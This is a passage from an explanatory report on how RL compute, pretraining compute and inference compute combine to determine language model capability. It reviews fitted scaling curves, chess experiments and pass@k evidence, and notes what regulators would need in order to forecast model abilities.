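A's pretraining compute is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and B's is well below it, but their total compute is identical. Neither comparison is very useful. A's extra pretraining lowers the removable part of its loss by about 3%, again with an exponent of 0.05, and should make it somewhat better across a wide range of subjects. B has had ten times as much RL, and the chart OpenAI published with o1 gives a rough idea of how much that might help. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads the chart as showing that 100 times more RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, or some 16 points for each tenfold increase. If the same rate applied here,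 B would be well ahead of A in mathematics, unless its weaker base model eliminated most of the gain.

Giving RL operations a higher weight would not fix the total, because the right weight differs between A and B. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 16 points, A needs another 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL to gain its next 16 points, and B needs another 5.4 × 10²⁵. Each RL operation adds ten times as many points to A's score as to B's because A has had less RL.

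### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

Inference compute, the compute used to produce output, confounds nearly all the comparisons so far, as it did OpenAI's first o1 results. Longer reasoning uses more of it, which can raise scores without further training. R1-Zero's score on AIME rises from 71.0% to 86.7% when it attempts each problem many times and submits its most common answer. One model in *RSI Arena* scored 66.7% on AIME 2026, against 21.7% for a model post-trained by Nvidia, but the higher-scoring model had trained on long reasoning and the Nvidia model had its reasoning switched off.

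Ord tried to separate the two effects for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model. He plotted its scores against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far its probable base model, Sonnet 3.6, fell below that line at its own shorter length. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning. On the hardest level of MATH, RL at equal length added about 6 percentage points and longer reasoning another 28. On GPQA Diamond the split was 9 and 15, and on a mock AIME it was 4 and 45. Some of the gain from longer reasoning is also due to RL, which taught the model to make use of reasoning up to 30 times as long.

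According to Ord, the first reasoning models added only about 1% to training compute, but most of their headline results needed about 30 times as much inference compute. A company uses the extra training compute once, but needs the extra inference compute every time somebody uses the model. A forecaster who credited the whole gain to RL compute would therefore overestimate how well a reasoning model performs when it has to answer briefly.

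Ord also compared the returns on inference compute and RL compute. On the o1 charts, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. At the rate of improvement on the RL chart, the same rise would take 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Such increases added little to total training compute while RL was a tiny share of it. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, as xAI indicated for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that perhaps one or two more jumps in RL compute were possible without adding much to the total.

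Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the 10,000-fold figure. That figure rests on slopes read from a few points on charts without absolute numbers, and better methods can change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as a common baseline, although at a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the slope of the o1 chart would cut Ord's figure from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, the same as for inference. Epoch AI also notes that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference compute.

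Its other reply is that developers can train the results of long reasoning back into a model. In distillation, a smaller or later model learns to imitate long solutions written by a strong one. DeepSeek did this with R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale RL scored 47.0%. R1's inference compute became training compute for a different model, and readers could not have told from the distilled model's pretraining or RL figures where its ability came from. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) allows for this and says the consequences for governance depend on whether inference compute mainly serves users or feeds further training inside the laboratory.

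Later data suggest that the amount of reasoning needed for a fixed level of performance falls quickly. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only threefold because GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls 5- to 10-fold per year. Part of that trend may be an artefact of benchmarks, on which distilled models do unusually well. The two OpenAI models also differ in more than their RL, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Ord's decomposition still seems right for the first reasoning models, but its percentages probably don't apply to current ones. The harder tasks that models now attempt also often still need long outputs.

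Developers, who can see their own training curves, have kept buying RL compute, so they evidently expect a worthwhile return, whatever the slope.

### What pretraining compute still predicts

The pretraining figure is still useful. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could predict a model's score after a given amount of RL quite well from its pretraining loss, which depends largely on pretraining compute when the method stays the same. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on mathematical text. Versions trained on more of the text, between 10 and 200 billion tokens, scored higher after the same RL and improved faster during it.

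Pretraining mattered even more when the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle and any correct attempt counted as a success. RL did little for this score in the larger models, and sometimes lowered it slightly, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The pretraining line is therefore especially relevant to whether a model could produce a dangerous result given many tries. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* also finds that pretraining gets the largest share of the best budget. Both findings come from simplified settings. The largest pretraining budget in the main chess experiments was 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 150,000 times smaller than the EU threshold.

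Testing the base model directly, instead of relying on its pretraining compute, still gives an incomplete guide to how much the model will gain from further training. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned different base models on the same specialist data and measured how quickly each improved. Some needed much less data than others to reach the same score, and their scores before fine-tuning didn't fully predict which ones would. Those earlier scores also changed a lot with the test setup. An inspector with access to the base model would still need to know what post-training followed.

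## Predicting capability from RL compute

In published experiments, a model's score rises with RL compute along a fairly regular curve, and researchers have forecast the second half of a long run from the first. Each curve applies to one model, one set of training problems and one recipe (the RL algorithm and settings). A forecaster needs the curve to make useful predictions, because the same total RL compute can lead to very different scores.

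### The S-shaped curve

The best-known formula comes from Khatri and colleagues, who call their preferred recipe ScaleRL:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, the average share of correct rollouts on problems held out from training. C is the RL compute used so far, which they measure in GPU-hours. The other symbols are constants for a given run:

- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
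- A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited RL compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, A − R₀.
- B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs around C_mid.

Suppose a model starts at 0.25 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with C_mid at 5,000 GPU-hours. The formula then gives these pass rates for two values of B:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 1.9 |
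|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20,000 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

With B at 1, the first 5,000 GPU-hours add 18 percentage points and the last 80,000 add between 5 and 6. Extending the run to a million GPU-hours would add less than 2 more. A higher B means a slower start and an earlier plateau. The 1.9 in the table is close to what Khatri and colleagues measured for ScaleRL in its standard form.

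Pretraining's power law, which removes about 11% of the reducible loss per tenfold increase in compute if its exponent is 0.05, has no such plateau within reach. The RL formula also turns into a power law once C is far above C_mid:

A − R ≈ (A − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^B

But here the exponent is B, and if B is 1, a tenfold increase in compute closes 90% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Loss and pass rate are different measures, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they show why an RL run can get close to its ceiling while a pretraining run is still improving slowly.

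Khatri and colleagues also fitted an ordinary power law to their longest run. The fit to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem. When they left out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling dropped to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and the actual run levelled off near 0.65.

### How well the curve predicts

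The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most of the experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers set aside 1,000 of those problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model attempt each one 16 times. To test a forecast, they fitted the curve to the early part of a run, extended it, and kept training to see whether later scores matched it.

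In its longest test, the study fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The later scores followed the curve closely. The early data gave a ceiling of 0.645, and a fit to the entire run gave 0.655. The difference is within the study's error margin of 0.02, which was estimated by repeating a smaller run three times. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, the study fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000, and the later scores again matched closely.

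These tests are easier than they sound. The fitted constants for the 8-billion-parameter run (C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours and B of 1.70) imply that the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours. Doubling the compute took it to 98%. Even if the model had started from zero, that increase would be worth at most about 3 percentage points, so a forecaster who predicted "slightly better than now" would have done nearly as well. Scout went from about 90% to 98% of its gain. Predicting the plateau from data that stopped before C_mid, where the curve is still getting steeper, would be more impressive.

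The beginning of a run doesn't help predict the rest either. Khatri and colleagues normally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the problems, because in less stable runs the pass rate often stalls early or strays from the curve. So a developer partway through a long run can forecast the rest reasonably well, but a regulator who receives a declaration before RL starts has no results to extrapolate from.

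These forecasts are also all for held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. In the main runs, scores on the separate AIME 2024 exam rose along with the pass rate on the held-out problems. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate kept rising, so an accurate forecast of the pass rate would have been a misleading guide to the benchmark scores.

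### The ceiling depends on the recipe

During RL, the generators and the trainers run the same model on different software, and rounding errors make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training calculation depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors matter. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. This fix changes the precision of some operations but not their number, so it would leave a FLOP count essentially unchanged.

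The fix's value depends on the rest of the recipe, so a forecaster can't add 9 points for every developer who uses it. When the researchers removed it from the complete ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling barely changed, although Scout did get worse. They also removed the other components one at a time, and each version reached about the same ceiling, though usually less efficiently.

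The differences between whole recipes were larger. Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with recipes modelled on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. The DeepSeek-style run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more rollouts hit the length limit before finishing. In their conference slides, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling. A developer could therefore report a very large amount of RL compute for a model that gained little capability from it.

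Even within ScaleRL, the constants change with the settings. The last column of this table applies the formula to the fitted values that the study published:

| Setting | Ceiling A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Share of eventual gain at 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 93% |
| Rollouts of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 44% |
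| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 46% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 80% |
| Maths and code together, maths score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 | 93% |
| Maths and code together, code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 88% |

At 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made almost all of its gain, while the run with longer rollouts has more than half of its gain still to come. Longer rollouts give worse results early in training but better results by the end. A forecaster who saw only the same RL total for both runs couldn't tell which developer would still benefit much from further training.

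The last two rows come from a single run. It has one RL compute total but two curves, because its maths and code scores rise at different rates towards different ceilings.

The fine-tuning done just before RL matters too. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) tried the main elements of ScaleRL on a very weak model with half a billion parameters, after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on competition problems in combinatorics and probability rose only from 2.5% to 5.8%. The paper's own method reached 14.2% by fine-tuning the model on several worked solutions to each problem, instead of one solution each to a larger number of problems, and generating more rollouts for the problems that RL failed on. The test covered only one tiny model and a narrow set of problems, but it shows that ScaleRL doesn't work well everywhere.

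### Developers who report a straight line

Some large developers describe their RL results without any plateau. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's success rate on its training problems grew in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps, both with one attempt and with 16. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the same log-linear pattern over many thousands of steps for a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters. As a formula, it is

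R = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute, R₀ is the score at that amount, and b sets the gain from each tenfold increase. Ord's estimate of 16 AIME points per tenfold increase in OpenAI's RL compute takes this form.

The straight line can't continue forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. An S-shaped curve is also nearly straight on a logarithmic scale between 20% and 80% of the eventual gain. That stretch covers a 16-fold increase in compute when B is 1 and about a fourfold increase when B is 1.9. Shen and colleagues, who used a straight line for their chess models, treat it as a local approximation and not as evidence of unlimited gains. Meta's and Microsoft's results are therefore compatible with a ceiling that their runs hadn't reached.

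Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the straight line with the S-curve. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, fitted both formulas, and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. Over the first 200 steps the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, so a forecaster could not have used the early data to choose between them. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained on mathematics with some added coding problems levelled off, and its average score stayed closer to the S-curve.

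The forecasts were reliable for maths benchmarks but much less so for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated during training. RL on the same maths problems moved the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest why both formulas fit. In their mathematical model, RL mostly changes how often a language model chooses each of the problem-solving strategies it already has. They prove that both formulas closely approximate the resulting improvement over a short enough stretch of training. The proof relies on strong simplifications, such as a single training problem, but it supports the point that a close fit over a short range is weak evidence about later improvement.

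Interconnects' *How to scale RL* argues that these curves are most useful for comparing design choices on the same starting model, and are still very far from pretraining's scaling laws. That seems right, since Khatri and colleagues built the method mainly to find out which recipes were worth scaling up.

### Forecasting across model sizes

A formula that covers several model sizes would be more useful to a regulator, who could apply it to a model that nobody has trained yet. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked for such a formula using seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models share an architecture, and the researchers trained them all with the same RL method on mathematics problems.

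They measured the failure rate, L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, and found that

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

Here N is the number of parameters and C is RL compute, this time in FLOP. E(N) sets the starting level for a model of that size. The exponent k(N) is the learning efficiency. If k were 0.1, a tenfold increase in RL compute would cut the failure rate by about 21%. k rises with model size toward a limit, K_max, and reaches half of that limit at size N₀.

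Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to the models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it closely predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. They also found that efficiency gains slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one for the same compute, because it used less compute per step and so trained for more steps.

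This is the best evidence so far that results from small models can help predict the outcome of RL on a bigger one. But the formula has no ceiling below 100%, so it shares the weakness of the power law that Khatri and colleagues rejected. It probably works here because the runs were short enough that the models were still improving quickly. The largest run used around 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold for total training compute.

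The formula's constants don't carry over between model families either. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models, the same type of formula fitted very well, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama peaked at around 50% on the held-out problems, compared with around 59% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The models are nearly the same size and were trained with the same RL method, so a forecaster would have needed a separate fit for each family.

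Tan and colleagues found that a developer can reuse RL problems several times, which eases the worry that it will run out of them. They kept the total amount of training fixed and drew it from smaller and smaller sets of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but at 100 times the model began to overfit, meaning that it did worse on new problems. A forecaster therefore can't use the number of distinct problems in a training set to estimate how much useful RL a developer can do with it, unless the developer also discloses how often it repeated them.

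### Dividing the same budget differently

Two developers can use the same model, the same problems and the same total compute and still get different results, depending on how they divide the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured RL compute as a number of rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × steps

Suppose each step uses 32 problems. With about 1.6 million rollouts, a developer can train for 6,400 steps at 8 rollouts per problem or for 100 steps at 512. The better choice depends on the size of the budget.

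The researchers used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to test such combinations on three base models. With a small budget, generating few rollouts per problem and taking many steps worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of rollouts per problem rose and then levelled off. In one set of experiments, they tried up to 2,048 rollouts per problem, but 512 remained best at the largest budgets.

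The reason for the increase differed between easy and hard problems. On problems that the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, more rollouts mainly made it more consistent. On problems it solved less than about 6% of the time, it needed many attempts to find a correct solution, and without one there was nothing to reinforce. The point at which extra rollouts stopped helping also varied with the base model, the number of problems and their difficulty.

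Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem made little difference. But they only compared values from 8 to 32, and they reduced the number of problems per step to compensate, so the two results don't really conflict. A forecaster can probably ignore small differences in rollouts per problem but should ask about large ones.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided the budget by type of work instead:

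C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

C_search is the compute used to generate rollouts, C_learning is the compute used to update the model, and C_reward is the compute used to run any model that scores the rollouts. Experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model tested which split of compute among the three gave the highest reward during training. When a simple program scored the rollouts, the best runs put about 72% of the compute into updates. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model checked the steps of each solution, they put in about 44%, partly because the reward model used some of the compute.

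The study is weaker evidence about how much the division affects capability. The best run with each type of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on two maths benchmarks. With 500 test questions, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Wilhelm and Kao also updated only a small set of added parameters, generated two rollouts per problem, and repeated few of their runs. They present their method as a way to choose which runs to try next, not as a guarantee of better results.

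Regardless of those scores, they recommend that developers report rollout, update and scoring compute separately, alongside the total. Two runs of 10²³ FLOP aren't the same if one developer used a third of the compute to run a reward model and the other used almost none for scoring.

### When there may be no law to find

Researchers have also looked for RL scaling laws in video games, the traditional setting for RL. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Google DeepMind's Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average return, the average number of reward points an agent collects per game, is the obvious measure of skill but was a poor one for forecasting. In Starpilot it closely followed a line over the fitted range but departed from the line beyond it, and in Craftax it didn't follow a line even within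 the fitted range.

They had more success with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The games have only one player, so the researchers gave every pair of agents the same set of levels and counted the agent with the higher return on each level as its winner. Elo rose by about 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and about 224 in Craftax, so an agent with ten times the compute of another would beat it roughly four times out of five.

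Zheng and colleagues fitted this line to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP. When converted to win rates, the forecasts were off by about 6% at ten times that compute and about 11% at a hundred times, where they were too high in both games. These are respectable results over a much wider range of compute than Khatri and colleagues tested.

A regulator usually needs to know whether a model can do a specific task, such as carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. An Elo score only measures an agent relative to the others in its group. It could show that a new model will probably beat the previous one without showing that either can do the task. Average return is closer to the absolute measure a regulator wants, but the researchers couldn't predict it.

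Craftax also produced a reversal. The larger of two networks did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again by 10¹⁵. The researchers think this happened because the agents switched skills. They first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they found that entering a dungeon earned more reward. Replacing one skill with another didn't require a larger network, and the smaller one could play more games for the same compute.

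Zheng and colleagues conclude that there may be no single law for every RL environment. They tested only one algorithm, on agents far simpler than language models, so their exact numbers don't apply to reasoning models. But RL for reasoning models also mixes tasks with different rewards, and one Olmo 3 model's chat scores fell as its instruction-following improved, which suggests that a single law may not fit all of those tasks either.

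### What a forecaster needs besides the total

Even the total together with the current score isn't enough. Suppose a model started at 0.25 and has reached 0.43 after 5,000 GPU-hours of RL. It could be on the curve from the earlier example, with a ceiling of 0.61 and C_mid at 5,000. It could also have a ceiling of 0.52 and C_mid at 2,500. Both curves pass through 0.43 at exactly the same point, if B is 1:

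| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Ceiling of 0.61 | Ceiling of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20,000 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

A second score at 20,000 GPU-hours would separate the two. The most useful addition to an RL total is therefore a series of scores from the run, starting with the score before RL, each with the compute used up to that point. Finding A, B and C_mid takes at least three later scores, and a forecaster would want many more because real scores are noisy. Khatri and colleagues had about 75 evaluation points for their longest run and considered that few.

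These scores reflect the effect of the recipe without revealing how it works, which also helps the developer, who may regard the recipe as a trade secret.

The forecaster would still need to know some of the settings, mainly to tell when an old curve no longer applies. The most important are the batch size, the maximum rollout length, the number of rollouts per problem, the number and type of problems, and any changes to these during the run. If a developer doubles the rollout length halfway through, the ceiling fitted to the first half is probably too low. The forecaster would also need a new curve for each new base model, since pretraining changes both the starting point and the gains from RL. The compute figures need a common unit, since a curve in GPU-hours shifts when the developer changes chips.

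The choice of test matters at least as much. A developer's own held-out problems will usually give the smoothest curve, but they are the least informative about abilities the RL didn't target. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should ask for scores on a cybersecurity test at the same points in the run. Cheng, Huang and colleagues could extrapolate coding and planning scores only poorly, so even those figures would support only a short forecast. The regulator would need new scores each time the developer added a substantial amount of RL.

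## How the base model changes what RL compute buys

The same amount of RL compute can improve one base model a lot and another very little, so a forecaster has to consider the pretraining and RL figures together. The clearest evidence of how the two combine comes from a chess study by Shen and colleagues, which produced a single formula covering both stages. The formula fits small chess models well, but its numbers don't apply to frontier language models.

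### The chess experiments

Chess suits this question because small models can learn to play it reasonably well, which makes it practical to repeat the whole training process many times. Shen and colleagues wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games played online. The training runs ranged from about 200 million to 52 billion tokens.

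The models then went through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which here list possible continuations of a game one after another. In the RL stage, a rollout earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise.

For the RL runs, the researchers took models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters and stopped pretraining each at several points, which gave them 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. The fine-tuning and RL recipes were the same throughout, so differences in the results come from the base model and the amount of RL. They fitted the formula to scores on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because the stronger models were close to their limit on the easiest puzzles and few models could solve the hardest.

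### One formula for both stages

The formula is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt, and C is RL compute in FLOP. The other terms are:

- L is the pretraining loss, measured on human games the model hasn't seen.
- C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, which the researchers set at 10²⁰ FLOP.
- f(L) is the score at that reference amount.
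- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens.
- g(N, T) is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

This is the straight-line formula for RL, which locally approximates the S-shaped curve, with both constants now calculated from the base model.

The loss term fits very well. Shen and colleagues ranked the models by pretraining loss and by score after RL, and the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. The differences between base models therefore persisted with more RL, and pretraining loss predicted the models' order more accurately.

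The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute is harder to predict. It had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, and model size had a weaker effect. When the researchers refitted the formula with one model size left out at a time, ten times more pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain, and ten times more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

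The formula was tested by predicting each run from the other 35. The typical error was about 2 percentage points when the pretraining loss was estimated from the model's size and token count, and 1 point when the measured loss was used. Some models barely improved during RL, so a 2-point error could be larger than their entire gain. The formula did worst when predicting all the 680-million-parameter runs from smaller models, with an error of nearly 5 points. A regulator would mostly want to make this kind of prediction, from smaller models to larger ones.

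The base model also affects the ceiling of an RL run. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate this ceiling. Across ten of them, the estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. All ten models had the same size and RL recipe, so a forecast based only on those two facts could have been wrong by a factor of four. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* gives a theoretical version of this result, in which quadrupling the pretraining data halves the error that remains after very long RL.

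### The same RL on two base models

Suppose two chess models have the same number of parameters, but B has trained on more games than A. A's pretraining loss is 0.55 and B's is 0.50. At the reference compute of 10²⁰ FLOP, the fitted function is

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L)

This gives 0.142 for A and 0.242 for B. Shen and colleagues also published fits for 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL, and a rougher one for the score before RL, so the same two losses give a full comparison:

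| RL compute (FLOP) | Model A (loss 0.55) | Model B (loss 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 10% |
| 10¹⁸ | 9.1% | 16.6% |
| 10¹⁹ | 11.6% | 20.4% |
| 10²⁰ | 14.2% | 24.2% |

Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 2.6 points to model A's score and 3.8 to model B's. A with 10²⁰ FLOP of RL scores lower than B with 10¹⁸, so a regulator who ranked these two by RL compute would get the order wrong. Pretraining compute alone would not account for the rise in B's score from 10% to 24% with more RL.

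A regulator couldn't simply ask for the pretraining loss and put it into a formula like this one. All the chess models used the same vocabulary, and the researchers measured their loss on the same games. Language model developers use different vocabularies and test texts, so their loss figures aren't directly comparable.

### The best share for RL

The rise in the best RL share from 5% to 32% of the total budget came from actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model. Shen and colleagues then used their formula to score untested training plans. These covered 13 model sizes, up to 2 billion parameters, and budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, with about 400 ways of splitting each budget. Larger models became the best choice as the budget grew, and the best RL share rose with them, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

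The predicted score hardly changes near the best split, so a developer could choose a noticeably different RL share and score almost as well. An unusual RL share in a declaration is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained inefficiently.

These shares also rest on the assumption that one developer pays for both stages. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on a base model that Moonshot had already pretrained, so Cursor could only choose how much training compute to add.

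The largest budget in the calculation, 10²¹ FLOP, is 10,000 times smaller than the EU's threshold and more than 100,000 times smaller than the largest training runs. The trend towards a larger RL share could continue, level off or reverse at those scales. Chess also differs from language in ways that affect the numbers. Loss fell much faster with extra training data than it does for language models (the fitted exponents are 0.68 for chess and about 0.28 for language), and a chess model needs no general knowledge. Shen and colleagues don't offer their exponents as predictions for language models.

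### The same pattern in language models

Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mostly on mathematical text, and its results parallel both parts of the chess formula. Across 14 versions of the model, those with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. All 14 versions were the same size, so the results don't test the part of the formula that depends on model size.

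Cursor found a similar relationship in a coding model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, given small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining on code. Each version then had a short round of fine-tuning and an identical RL run. Versions with lower loss before RL earned higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's summary of the work, Rush describes better base knowledge as "reliably translating into a better agent". Three versions of one model are weak evidence for "reliably", but the result is valuable because it comes from a commercial developer working on realistic coding tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found that, for the same compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard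 problems unlike those in training.

What the pretraining data contains can matter more than how much compute the developer spends on it. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and tried RL on versions saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL could already raise accuracy on primary-school maths problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at that stage didn't improve at all. RL did much less for competition problems, so the researchers tried two changes to pretraining:

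- A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same 50 billion tokens reached higher scores, but RL added no more to them than it had for the smaller model.
- The 1-billion-parameter model with another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, gained substantially more from RL.

By the 6 × N × D rule, the larger model took four times the original pretraining compute, and the extra data took 1.2 times. A forecaster who used pretraining compute to predict the gain from RL would have wrongly expected the larger model to gain more. The chess formula has no term for the content of the data because every chess model was trained on the same kind of games.

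### Does RL add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They call the second effect sharpening. Most of the evidence compares pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, with pass@k, the share solved at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

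pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose there are two such problems, and RL raises the model's success rate to 50% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

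| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 nearly tripled, mostly in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell throughout. Given many attempts, a similar base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The version trained with RL solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

A model could guess the right answer to a maths problem in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest solvable problems in a primary-school maths set. The pattern also appeared in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Distillation had a different effect. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs beat its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned to solve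 problems that the base model couldn't.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but dispute what it means. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, such as a program that checks answers.) If one of 8 rollouts on a problem succeeds, that suggests a success rate of around 1/8 per attempt, so at least one success in 256 attempts is almost certain. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

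They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable, which hid the gain in the average. When they trained only on problems with no successes among the 8 rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but by less than half a point on three. On the fourth, AIME 2025, the rise from 53.3% to 63.3% amounts to three problems. This is good evidence that a better training method can prevent the loss, but weaker evidence that RL adds much.

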